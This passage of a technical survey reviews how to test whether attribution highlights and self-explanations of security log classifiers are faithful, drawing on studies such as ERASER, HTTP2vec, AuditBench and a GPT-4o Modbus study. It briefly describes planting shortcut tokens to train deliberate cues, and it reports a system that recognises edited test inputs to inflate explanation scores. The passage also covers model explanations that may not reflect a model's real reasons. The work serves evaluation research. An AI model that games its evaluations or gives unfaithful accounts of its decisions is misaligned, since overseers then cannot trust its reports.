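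They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On a news classification task, a network with equal weights on every word had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned attention, so shuffling the weights could hardly have mattered there. They then trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the new attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did.

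Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simple model that processed each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, this model had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from the network trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently pointed to useful words. This doesn't show that they were faithful, because a word can be useful to the simple model even if the original network did not rely on it.

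The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative attention patterns are a reason for caution when looking for the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace accept that a text may contain several sufficient reasons, but think a model should then highlight all of them. In the invented request, a network could shift its attention from A to B with little effect on the score, and each pattern would be incomplete rather than wrong. Jain and Wallace also found that attention performed better when a few words were strong signs of a label, as in the notes of diabetic patients. Attack strings may be similarly strong signs, but neither paper tested security records.

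*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) explains part of the problem. A token's effect on a layer depends on the size and direction of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Models often give the first token a lot of attention, for example, although it adds little to the result. Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures by blanking out the tokens that each ranked highest. Raw attention was the worst at finding the tokens that mattered, even after they excluded tokens that get a lot of attention but add little. It also did worst when they blanked out the lowest-ranked tokens instead and measured accuracy on three sets of questions, one of them with yes/no answers.

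Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention identified influential parts of a prompt fairly well for some models and badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a weight for each attention head by removing random tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. With these weights, attention performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each new text using many token removals. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports good results without such training, using a score based on how consistently a token receives the most attention across layers. Attention therefore carries information about what influenced the output, but an unadjusted attention heat map is still weak evidence of what drove a security decision.

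### Difficulties with log entries

Deleting tokens from a log entry can break its format, whereas a film review usually stays readable with words missing. A request without its `HTTP/1.1`, for example, is malformed. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin warn that a model trained on well-formed requests may react to the broken format rather than to the missing token. More generally, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that removing tokens can create inputs unlike the training data. They describe one method that uses a second language model to fill the gaps with likely text. In a log, that model would also have to produce valid addresses, paths and codes.

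Attack strings usually span many tokens. Deleting one `../` from `../../etc/passwd` still leaves an obvious attack, so one-token removal can give every token in the path a low score. Shapley values can also understate the path's importance. Suppose the path has eight tokens and affects the classifier's score only when all eight are present, `sqlmap` is a single token, and either string is enough to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.97. When tokens are added in random order, `sqlmap` is added before the path is complete eight times out of nine, and the whole increase is then attributed to it. Its Shapley value is 0.77, while each token in the path gets about 0.01. An analyst would see a bright `sqlmap` and an almost colourless path, although either string alone raises the score by the same amount.

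Scoring whole strings or fields avoids this problem and requires less computation. A request divided into ten parts has only 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly. But the highlight can't be finer than the parts, and someone has to choose those parts, preferably before seeing any scores.

Timestamps and addresses are hard to highlight usefully because they are split into fragments that mean little separately. If a model reads numbers digit by digit, removing the last token of 203.0.113.17 produces 203.0.113.1, a different machine rather than a missing address. A highlight on `113` alone is no use to an analyst. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, software can add up the fragments' scores to get the total credit for the address. Adding up the scores from removing one token at a time does not give the effect of removing the whole address.

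### HTTP2vec and the 2023 log benchmark

*HTTP2vec* (Gniewkowski, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to highlight web requests by removing tokens. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on normal requests and used it to turn each request into a list of 3,072 numbers. A separate, much simpler classifier learned to divide these lists into normal and anomalous. To explain a decision, the researchers removed one token at a time, recomputed the list and measured how far it moved towards the boundary between the two classes. They rescaled these distances to run from 0 to 1 within each request, subtracted the average and coloured the tokens that pointed towards an anomaly.

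The rescaling hides how large the effects were. If the invented request contained only tokens A and B, the same procedure applied to its probabilities would stretch the small gap between 0.02 and 0.03 to the full range from 0 to 1. The display would then colour `sqlmap` and leave the path blank.

On CSIC 2010, the dataset later used to test CEF-Log, many of the highest-scoring tokens were fragments. When Gniewkowski and colleagues added up the scores over 50 similar requests, the backslash got 203, `r` got 175 and `+` got 68, compared with about 10 each for the database commands `DROP` and `SELECT`. Adding scores favours tokens that occur often. They linked the backslash to attacks that insert line breaks, but they found that every anomalous request in the dataset ended with a different line-break code from the normal ones. This difference may account for some of the backslash's score.

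The highlights were more informative on another dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the classifier was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.999. Gniewkowski and colleagues had already removed several giveaways, including a header that appeared in every attack. The highlights fell on the `Accept` and `Accept-Encoding` headers, which tell a server what formats the browser can handle. These headers were nearly identical across the attack requests, so the classifier could recognise the attacks from them rather than from what the attacks tried to do. The highlights led the researchers to this flaw, which they could confirm in the data.

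Karlsen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Log Analysis, Security, and Interpretation*, applied SHAP to a language model fine-tuned directly on logs. They trained five models on six datasets, three of web requests and three of supercomputer logs. The "anomalous" entries in the supercomputer logs were system alerts such as hardware errors, not attacks. The best model, DistilRoBERTa, had an average F1 score of 0.998. They explained eight of its decisions with TranSHAP, which removes or alters parts of the text to estimate a Shapley value for each word fragment.

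The plots highlighted malformed web addresses, attack code and, in one supercomputer log, the words `FATAL` and `INTERRUPT`. In the Apache web server log, they also highlighted individual IP addresses. Karlsen and colleagues note that a security expert might look at these too. But the training and test entries came from the same log, so the model could have memorised which addresses had sent attacks. Memorisation would work well on this test but fail when an attacker used a new address.

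DistilRoBERTa classified about 135 entries per second on Karlsen and colleagues' hardware. At that speed, explaining a 150-token entry with 2*n* + 1 runs would take roughly two seconds, which is practical for alerts but not for every line in a busy log. They thought the highlights would help analysts and took them as a sign that the model's attention was on the important parts of each entry. But SHAP does not measure attention, and they judged the plots by eye, without removing the highlighted tokens to see whether the label changed.

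## How can one test whether a highlight is faithful?

A tester can check highlights like those of Karlsen and colleagues by changing the marked tokens, running the classifier again and comparing the results.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual measures come from research on ordinary text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each label, and proposed two scores for faithfulness. Let F(*x*) be the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full record *x*, and let H be the highlighted tokens. Then

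- comprehensiveness = F(*x*) − F(*x* without H)
- sufficiency = F(*x*) − F(H alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because a sufficient highlight has a low score, so "sufficiency gap" is clearer. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted tokens made the classifier more confident in its decision.

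In the invented web request, A is the path `../../etc/passwd` and B is the scanner name `sqlmap`:

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 | 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 |
| B | 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87 | 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 |

A tester who tried only deleting A would judge the highlight worthless, while one who tried only keeping A and deleting the rest would judge it nearly perfect. Both results are needed to show that A is sufficient for the label but not necessary.

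The example keeps the rest of the request, such as `GET` and `HTTP/1.1`, throughout. Under DeYoung and colleagues' definition, the classifier would receive only the string `../../etc/passwd`, which is not a request. Keeping the other tokens makes sense for logs, but they may contribute to the score, so a tester has to report which ones were kept.

### Flip rates and deletion curves

If a classifier returns only labels, a tester can still count how many change when words are masked. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the highlighted words and reported this flip rate in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. A high flip rate suggests that a highlight is faithful if the test removes the highlighted words, but unfaithful if the test keeps only those words. The measure is coarse, since a fall in score from 0.97 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a fall from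 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip. In the invented request, removing either string alone does not change the label.

Attribution methods score every token, so the tester has to choose how many of the top tokens to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number that people had marked in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the resulting falls in probability, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In a 60-token log entry, 1% is less than one token, so it is better to increase the cut-off by whole tokens or strings.

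The AOPC depends on how the classifier combines its evidence as well as on the quality of the ranking. Removing A from the invented request lowers the score by 0.02, and removing B as well brings the total drop to 0.87, so the AOPC is the average of the two, 0.445. The opposite order gives 0.45, the highest value any ranking can get. A second classifier might also score the request 0.97 with both strings and 0.10 with neither, but need both to call it malicious. Removing either string would then lower the score by the full 0.87, so every ranking would get an AOPC of 0.87. The second classifier's highlights would look almost twice as faithful, even if both classifiers' strings were ranked in the best possible order.

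*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar pair of toy models with four inputs. Possible scores ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the model that needed only one input from a pair, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the model that needed both. Even the worst ranking for the second model therefore outscored the best ranking for the first. Among real language models tested on the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared models by their raw scores.

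Edin and colleagues find the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each record, then rescale the score so that those limits become 0 and 1. An exact search is feasible for a request divided into ten parts, as it was for Shapley values. For longer inputs, they use an approximate search that follows only the most promising orders. When the limits are close together, rescaling exaggerates small differences. It would turn the 0.445 and 0.45 of the invented request into 0 and 1, although the two rankings are about equally good. A tester who rescales should therefore publish the limits too.

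### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit replaces part of a record to test whether the label reverses. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked language models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own answer. They then had each model classify the edited text in a new chat session, so that the earlier request for the opposite answer could not influence the classification.

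Suppose the classifier's explanation for flagging the invented request is the path, and its edit replaces the path with `report.pdf`. If this has the same effect as deleting the path, the score stays at 0.95 and the explanation fails the test. An edit that also replaces `sqlmap` with a browser name would pass. Passing shows that the edit as a whole was enough to reverse the label, but some of the changes may have been unnecessary, since rewriting the entire request would also pass. The tester can undo the changes one at a time to see which were necessary.

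Madsen and colleagues tested only texts that the model had classified correctly. They asked for an edit that would produce the opposite of the true label, so if the model was already wrong, an edit that changed nothing would have passed. On security data, excluding misclassified texts would remove the false alarms, which are most of what analysts have to explain. Asking for the opposite of the label the classifier gave would be better. Madsen and colleagues also point out that failures are less informative than successes, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation. They tried several wordings and regard a failure with even one as a serious problem, since ordinary users will phrase the question in their own way.

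### Planted cues

Removal and editing tests have no answer key, because nobody knows the classifier's true reasons. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by teaching models a shortcut on purpose. Adapted to web requests, their procedure would be:

1. Invent two tokens that occur nowhere in the data, one to mean "malicious" and one to mean "benign".
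2. Copy some of the requests, insert one of the tokens at a random place in each, and set the label to match the token, whatever else the request contains.
3. Train one model on the original data plus these copies and another on the original data alone.
4. Give both models new requests that all contain a planted token. The model trained on the copies should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
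5. Produce highlights for the model that learned the shortcut and check whether the planted token comes out on top.

Step 4 justifies treating the token as the true reason, because nothing else in those requests predicts the label. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments on film reviews and online comments, the models that had seen the planted tokens were at least 99.7% accurate, and the others 50%. The researchers then measured precision (the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked ones) and how far down the ranking they had to go to find all the planted tokens.

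They also planted harder cues, such as a token that affects the label only when another is present and a pair of tokens whose order decides the label. Methods that did well on the simple cue did not necessarily do well on these. On one older type of network, gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 for single tokens in film reviews but 0.35 when a second token had to be present.

None of these cues resembles the invented request, where either of two strings is enough. Testers should plant that kind of cue too, because real attacks often leave several signs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that results from planted cues don't carry over to the model and data one cares about. Planting cues can therefore rule out a poor highlighting method before deployment, but it cannot confirm that the highlight on a particular alert is faithful.

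### What can spoil a removal test

In removal tests, as in attribution by removal, the classifier may react to the gap itself. Encoders usually learn to fill in masked words with 12% or 15% of the text hidden, but a deletion curve can end with all of it hidden. One response is to remove the highlighted tokens from the whole dataset and train a new model. Madsen and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct labels into the new model's input and tests a different model from the one in use. The retraining in the MOLOT case also tested a different model from the one in use.

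Their alternative is to fine-tune the classifier to handle masked tokens. They leave half of each batch of examples whole and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. At test time, a statistical check compares the network's internal values for the masked input with those for randomly masked validation examples. The check can detect an unfamiliar input, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is familiar. This approach requires control over training, and the fine-tuned model must be the one deployed.

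Madsen and colleagues also recompute the attribution scores after each round of masking. In the invented request, B looks unimportant until A is masked, so a ranking computed only once could place B last.

Sensitivity to gaps also makes the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) manipulated *ERASER*'s measures by adding a component that recognises whether an input is a whole text or one of the test's edited versions, so that the system can answer each differently. On reports of medical trials, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen tokens rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2%. A security classifier could show a similar effect by accident if it treated every broken request as harmless, because any deletion would then look important.

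Deleting, masking and substituting tokens can each affect the score in a different way:

| Edit to the scanner name | What the classifier receives | What else could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | `User-Agent:` | An empty header is unusual in itself |
| Mask it | `User-Agent:` and a mask token | Fine-tuning may not have included the mask token |
| Substitute a browser name | `User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0` | The new name is evidence for "benign" |

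In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, LIME found the planted cues more often in most settings when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Deleting words worked worst on average. They suspect that the models had been given the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. Some models have no mask token. If two kinds of edit give different results on the same logs, the tester should report both.

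Masking highlighted words also tells us little if the classifier would give the same label with almost every word masked. Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word in texts from two datasets, and fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2 changed. The models were doing badly on these tasks and gave most texts the same label, so no highlight could have scored well. After fine-tuning, masking every word changed between 57% and 81% of the labels on one of the datasets, where the task is to compare two sentences, and the test became informative.

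A security classifier's default label will often be "benign", as with the invented request, which scores 0.10 without the two strings. Deleting all the tokens in a harmless record then leaves its label unchanged, so every highlight on it will have low comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap, whether or not it is faithful. Results for malicious and benign labels therefore belong in separate columns. A highlight that explains a "benign" label is testable mainly when the record also contains something suspicious, as the MOLOT package did.

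Longer highlights have an unfair advantage in these tests. If a highlight covers the entire record, the sufficiency gap is zero, and removing the highlight produces the full fall that comes from emptying the record. Fayyaz and colleagues controlled for length by masking the same number of words for every method.

Huang and Chan found a less obvious form of the problem in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These measures treat each token's attribution score as a probability instead of using a cut-off. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros, and a high result is good. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, and the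 gradient methods other than Huang and Chan's own got less than 0.09.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency of the nine methods on both models tested. But on a set of short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when the share was above about one half. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly. This is discouraging for security displays, since a highlight that marks half the record is of little use to an analyst.

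Their results also show that blanking tokens does more than remove evidence. A Soft-NC value of 1 means the output moved as far as it would have if every token had been blanked. On a set of yes/no questions, even random scores gave an average Soft-NC of about 1.9 with Llama, so partly blanked text evidently disturbed the model more than fully blanked text did.

The test needs a random baseline because removing any part of a record may lower the score. DeYoung and colleagues averaged theirs over ten random rankings. On sentence pairs, attention highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, not far above the 0.081 for random tokens. In logs, the random tokens should match the highlighted ones in both number and grouping. If the highlight is a single eight-token path, deleting eight scattered tokens is too hard a baseline to beat, because it damages the request in eight places instead of one.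 Strings drawn only from timestamps would be too easy a baseline.

### Can large models answer after the evidence has gone?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, argues that removal tests are unsuitable for explanations that large language models write about themselves. The tests assume that the model bases its decision on the input, but a large model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. A security model might likewise recognise a request from a public dataset, or predict from `/download?file=` what usually follows in an attack.

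The paper also raises practical objections. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing even a comma can change the label. Unnatural text can make the model refuse to answer. Edits written by a language model may contain patterns that the same model or another one detects.

These are good reasons to add controls, but removal tests can still be useful. The paper accepts that an unchanged label can be evidence against an explanation. If the highlight marks the path as the reason and the classifier gives the same label without it, the analyst learns that the label did not depend on the path. The test cannot show whether, without the path, the model relied on another string, which would mean the highlight was incomplete, or on background knowledge, in which case there may be nothing to highlight.

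Removing the whole record helps separate some of these cases. A model needs at least a fragment of a record to recognise it, so if the label stays the same without the record, it is probably a default. The opinion paper cites Fayyaz and colleagues among its evidence that models disregard their input, but Fayyaz and colleagues attributed the problem to a bias toward one label, and fine-tuning greatly reduced the problem on the sentence pairs. Their results are a better argument against testing highlights on a classifier that cannot do its task than evidence that models disregard their input.

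The paper recommends that testers allow for random variation, measure sensitivity to the prompt separately and check for reliance on background knowledge, but it does not supply a procedure. A simple procedure for logs would be to run each unchanged record several times, then make a harmless change, such as moving the timestamp by a second, and run it again. If harmless changes alone flip 6% of labels, an 8% flip rate after removing the highlighted tokens is little evidence that the highlights are faithful.

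Madsen and colleagues (2024) addressed the guessing problem with a redaction test. They replaced the words the model called important with a visible marker, told the model that the text might contain redactions, and allowed it to answer "unknown". A triage prompt could also offer "malicious", "benign" and "unknown". However, the model might answer "unknown" because the text contains a redaction, not because the missing words are necessary for its decision. Mentioning redaction in the prompt made little difference to Llama 2's accuracy on intact texts, but a tester would still have to redact random strings to rule out an effect from the redaction itself.

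### Why expert agreement and model grades measure plausibility

Comparing a highlight with the tokens an expert would choose can show whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, because the expert cannot see how the classifier reached its decision. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report overlap with human choices separately from their faithfulness scores. A language model that grades explanations has the same limitation if it sees only the explanation and a description of the attack.

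Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, used a language model to judge explanations. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains operating system logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. Five language models looked for attacks in the logs and wrote an explanation before each verdict. For each attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the researchers' record of their actions into a paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated from 1 to 5 how well that paragraph supported the model's explanation. The average rating was 3.79 for classification (deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack) and 4.64 for lateral movement (an attacker's spread from one machine to another).

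The judge was reasonably reliable at this task. Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations, and the judge came within one point of their agreed rating 93.3% of the time. There is no obvious sign of bias toward its own model family, since the two Gemini models had the lowest averages for classification. But the ratings cover only attacks the models found. GPT-5 averaged a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement despite finding only 2 of the 24 instances in the main tests. False alarms did not affect the scores, although both Gemini models flagged 18 of the 21 harmless log segments in one part of the benchmark.

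A high rating means the explanation matches the attack, but a model could describe every step correctly and still have made its decision because of one suspicious file name. Anand and colleagues' own study of false alarms suggests this could happen. In 18 of the 19 false alarms shared by at least four models, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. GPT-5, for example, cited a task called `clear_logs` that ran `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat`.

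Anand and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 relied on the name of the batch file, but their evidence is GPT-5's own explanation, whose faithfulness they did not test. They could test the explanation by giving the task and the file neutral names throughout the log and running the model again. If GPT-5 still raised the alarm, the names were not necessary for its verdict.

### What a test on logs should report

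Someone reading a faithfulness result for a log classifier needs at least the following:

- the version of the classifier, the full prompt, and the number of runs for each version of a record
- the number of records and how the tester chose them, with false alarms included and separate results for malicious and benign labels
- the type of edit, with one edited record printed in full
- the length of the highlights, in tokens and as a share of the record
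- the labels, and the probabilities if available, for the intact record, the record without the highlight, the highlight alone, and the record with everything removed
- the same results for random strings of matching length, averaged over several draws
- the flip rate after a harmless edit
- the number of refusals, "unknown" answers and outputs that the software could not read, counted separately from flips

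The number of records is especially important because security tests are often small. Five flips in 50 records are compatible with a true flip rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. For the invented request with only A highlighted, the four probabilities in the list would be 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10, if the frame of the request stays in place. A reader could infer from these that the path was enough for the label and that the highlight left out something else that was also enough.

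## What have tests on security records found?

Tests on security records so far provide only part of that list. The most detailed test of self-reported highlights is the Modbus study, in which Kong and colleagues deleted, isolated and edited the fields that GPT-4o had cited as evidence. Tests of attribution methods on security data are older, but most used program code or tables of numbers instead of logs.

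### GPT-4o on industrial network messages

Kong and colleagues turned each Modbus message into a line with six fields, such as:

`DIR:C2S FC:003 UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 IAT:B4 EX:0`

This is a request from a client to a server (`DIR`) with function code 3 (`FC`), which asks device 1 (`UNIT`) for stored values. `LEN` and `IAT` give the length of the message and the time since the previous one, each as one of a few ranges. `EX:0` means there was no error. GPT-4o did not receive the stored values or the network addresses.

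After labelling a message "normal" or "critical", GPT-4o copied out the supporting fields in a second call, with 100% span validity, and proposed one edit that should reverse the label. The researchers then ran the classifier prompt again on altered messages:

| Test | All messages | Critical | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the evidence: decision preserved | 95.64% | – | – |
| Remove the evidence: label flips | 73.15% | 95.27% | 44.19% |
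| Remove the evidence: average fall in confidence | 0.162 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Apply the proposed edit: label flips | 23.43% | – | – |

The percentages for keeping and removing the evidence fit a sample of 298 messages, with 161 flips among 169 critical messages and 57 among 129 normal ones. If that is the sample, the gap between the classes is far too large to be due to chance. The overall flip rate depends on the mix of critical and normal messages, so it would be close to 44% on a working network, where almost every message is normal.

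These results are good evidence that the cited fields mattered when GPT-4o labelled a message critical, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o can report how it reached a decision, because the prompts already identified the fields to worry about. The classifier prompt describes write commands without clear context as critical, very short gaps between messages as a sign of flooding, and undefined or malformed function codes as "immediately" critical. In the second call, GPT-4o had to copy such high-risk fields into the evidence, and it did so every time one occurred. A simple program that highlighted all of these fields might have done just as well without any information about how GPT-4o chose the label.

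The study also has no random baseline. The average fall in confidence rose from 0.084 with one field removed to 0.148 with two and 0.200 with three, which is half of the message's six fields. This could happen because each cited field carried evidence, or because any deletion disturbs the model. A comparison with randomly chosen fields would help to separate these explanations. Six fields have only 64 subsets, so GPT-4o could classify every subset for all 298 messages in 19,072 calls, for between $8 and $27 at the study's estimated cost. The same calls would give an exact Shapley value for every field, which would provide the missing comparison with an attribution method.

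*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) takes another approach to that comparison, using emails. It computes one set of SHAP values for the model's label and another for its written explanation, then measures how similar they are. High similarity means that the same tokens influenced both outputs, but the explanation may not name those tokens.

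The confidence figures in the Modbus study are harder to interpret than the flips. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the original label falls, and that probability must drop below 0.5 when the label flips. If GPT-4o had started at a confidence of 0.9, flips in 73% of cases would have produced an average fall of at least 0.29. The reported fall is 0.162, which suggests that the confidence refers to whichever label the model has just given. A change from "critical, 0.95" to "normal, 0.80" would then count as a fall of only 0.15, although the decision has reversed. Kong and colleagues sensibly treat the flips as the main result.

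### Why critical messages flipped more often

The gap most likely arises because the two labels need different kinds of evidence. Under the prompt, one strong warning sign can make a message critical, and signs of routine traffic are not supposed to outweigh it. If the warning sign is deleted, the rest of the message looks routine. A normal message contains nothing alarming, and a deletion often doesn't change that, as with other default labels.

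Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, found a similar imbalance in malware detectors. Setting malicious features to zero made a sample look benign, but setting benign features to zero usually changed nothing. The imbalance also affected LIME and SHAP, which need some of their altered copies of a sample to receive the opposite label. For one Android malware detector, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies labeled malicious, the minimum the researchers required. In one case, SHAP gave every feature of a benign app a score of zero, so an analyst would have seen no highlights.

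That account does not explain why 44% of the normal messages did flip. Damage to the message may have caused some of these flips, since a message without its `FC` field could look malformed, and the prompt treats malformed function codes as critical. However, missing fields do not generally make GPT-4o change a "normal" label. The sufficiency test removed everything except the evidence, and even if all its failures came from normal messages, about 90% of those messages kept their label. The function code may be an exception if GPT-4o usually cited it as evidence for "normal", because the sufficiency test would then have kept it and the removal test would have deleted it.

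Damage to the message is a poor explanation for the flips from critical to normal, since a malformed message should look more critical. The 95% figure is therefore more convincing than the 44% figure. A cleaner test would replace each cited field with `NA`, which the encoding already uses for missing values, although GPT-4o might treat `NA` as suspicious too.

Highlight length could also contribute to the gap. If GPT-4o cited three fields for a typical critical message and one for a typical normal message, the removal test would have taken more fields out of the critical messages. Results for each class at each highlight length would show whether length contributed.

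The proposed edits replace one value with another, such as changing `FC:129` (an error reply) to `FC:003` (an ordinary read request), so they avoid the problem of missing fields. Their success rate is low, at 23.43%, which may be partly because some messages have more than one warning sign. If both the function code and the timing are suspicious, correcting only one leaves the message critical, just as the invented web request stays malicious without `sqlmap`.

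Normal messages should have been easy to edit, because the prompt treats any message with an undefined function code as critical and GPT-4o only had to insert one. The low overall rate suggests that GPT-4o often failed to predict how it would classify the edited message under the same prompt, or did not write a valid edit, which also counted as a failure. A highlight can therefore mark fields that matter even when the accompanying "what if" suggestion is wrong.

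### Attribution methods on malware, alerts and network traffic

Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two used lists of features from Android apps or PDF files, one read the instructions in Android apps, and one looked for vulnerabilities in C code. The researchers removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured the score that remained. A lower average score means the method was better at finding features the network relied on.

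Integrated gradients did best, with the lowest average score across the four networks, 0.431. LRP averaged 0.454, LIME 0.582 and SHAP 0.823. The gap was widest on Android instructions, where only integrated gradients and LRP found features whose removal had much effect. C code is the closest of the four to log text because the network reads it as a sequence of tokens. On C code, LIME and integrated gradients scored almost the same, at 0.571 and 0.574.

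Some of these inputs were easier to edit than log entries, which rarely have a neutral value to substitute. An Android app can lack a given permission, so setting that feature to zero still describes a possible app. For Android instructions, Warnecke and colleagues substituted an instruction that does nothing.

LIME and SHAP also gave different highlights when run again on the same input. On average, fewer than half of their top features matched between runs, and SHAP's overlap was only 0.7% on instructions from Android apps. Some of these apps had more than 500,000 instructions, while LIME used 500 altered copies, so its random sampling could cover very little of the input. Results should be more stable for a short log entry, but an analyst would still need to know whether a second run would highlight different tokens.

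*PROVEX* (2025) reports strong results for a detector that reads a graph of computer activity. Removing the highlighted part of the graph lowered the detector's probability by 0.82, and keeping only that part left a sufficiency gap of 0.15. The paper presents this as evidence that the highlighted connections drove the decision. They were evidently important, but the results include no comparison with randomly chosen connections, and a highlight that covered most of the graph would also score well.

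Three other studies measured faithfulness as the correlation between features' attribution scores and how much the output changed when those features were replaced with neutral values. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. Bhusal and colleagues tested eight methods. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used alerts from a university security operations centre in Estonia. The researchers selected 20,000 groups of alerts that people had labelled "important" or "irrelevant", trained a recurrent network on 16,000 of them and tested the highlights on 2,000 of the rest. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) used four public datasets of network traffic.

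The table shows the four methods that all three studies tested. DeepLIFT is similar to LRP but compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. The El-Mahmoud figures are averages for one type of neural network.

| Method | Bhusal and colleagues | Kalakoti and colleagues | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, following protocol rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
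| Integrated gradients | 0.777 | 0.176 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.667 | 0.756 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.171 | 0.396 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.217 | 0.421 | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Integrated gradients came first in one study and last in another. The studies used different networks, data and test settings, so the table does not show which difference changed the ranking. The ranking also depends on the measure. Kalakoti and colleagues also checked whether adding features in order of importance steadily raised the output, and on that test integrated gradients came second, with 73.7%, ahead of SHAP and LIME. Someone choosing a method for a log classifier therefore has to test the methods on that classifier instead of relying on these rankings.

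The last two columns show results for LIME when its altered records must follow the rules of the data format. Ordinary LIME can produce impossible network records, such as one with an average packet size above the maximum or a TCP setting on traffic that does not use TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired the altered records to follow the rules. With the repaired records, LIME's faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six combinations where ordinary LIME had given the same top features on every run, the average overlap in top features fell to 0.575.

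The negative score does not prove that the repaired version of LIME is worse, because the faithfulness test can also produce impossible records. The test replaced the top-ranked features with their average values, which can make a record partly TCP, for example. It may have given higher scores to highlights that describe how the network handles impossible traffic. The comparison does show that the choice of altered records can change the conclusion about a method, which supports the objection to deleting fields from Modbus messages.

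The faithfulness scores from Bhusal and colleagues probably do not describe their log detector, because *Poster*, a 2024 conference summary by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, lists the same scores for four of the methods under PDF malware. The poster repeats the earlier experiments, so it does not add independent support. The evidence on logs in both publications is the sequence of ten file system events on which the methods disagreed.

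Part of that disagreement may come from the detector's design. The detector reads ten events, predicts the next, and raises an alarm if the actual event does not fit the prediction. Seven of the methods scored the ten earlier events. An eighth, DeepAID, searches for a similar normal sequence and shows what differs. It kept all ten events and changed only the eleventh, from an error to a successful verification. An analyst who sees only scores for the first ten events might look for a problem there, even though the eleventh triggered the alarm.

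### Attention in log anomaly detectors

*Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested attention in four detectors that read sequences of log events. The main data came from the Thunderbird supercomputer, so the anomalies were mostly system failures, not attacks. Each highlight marked a whole event instead of individual tokens within it.

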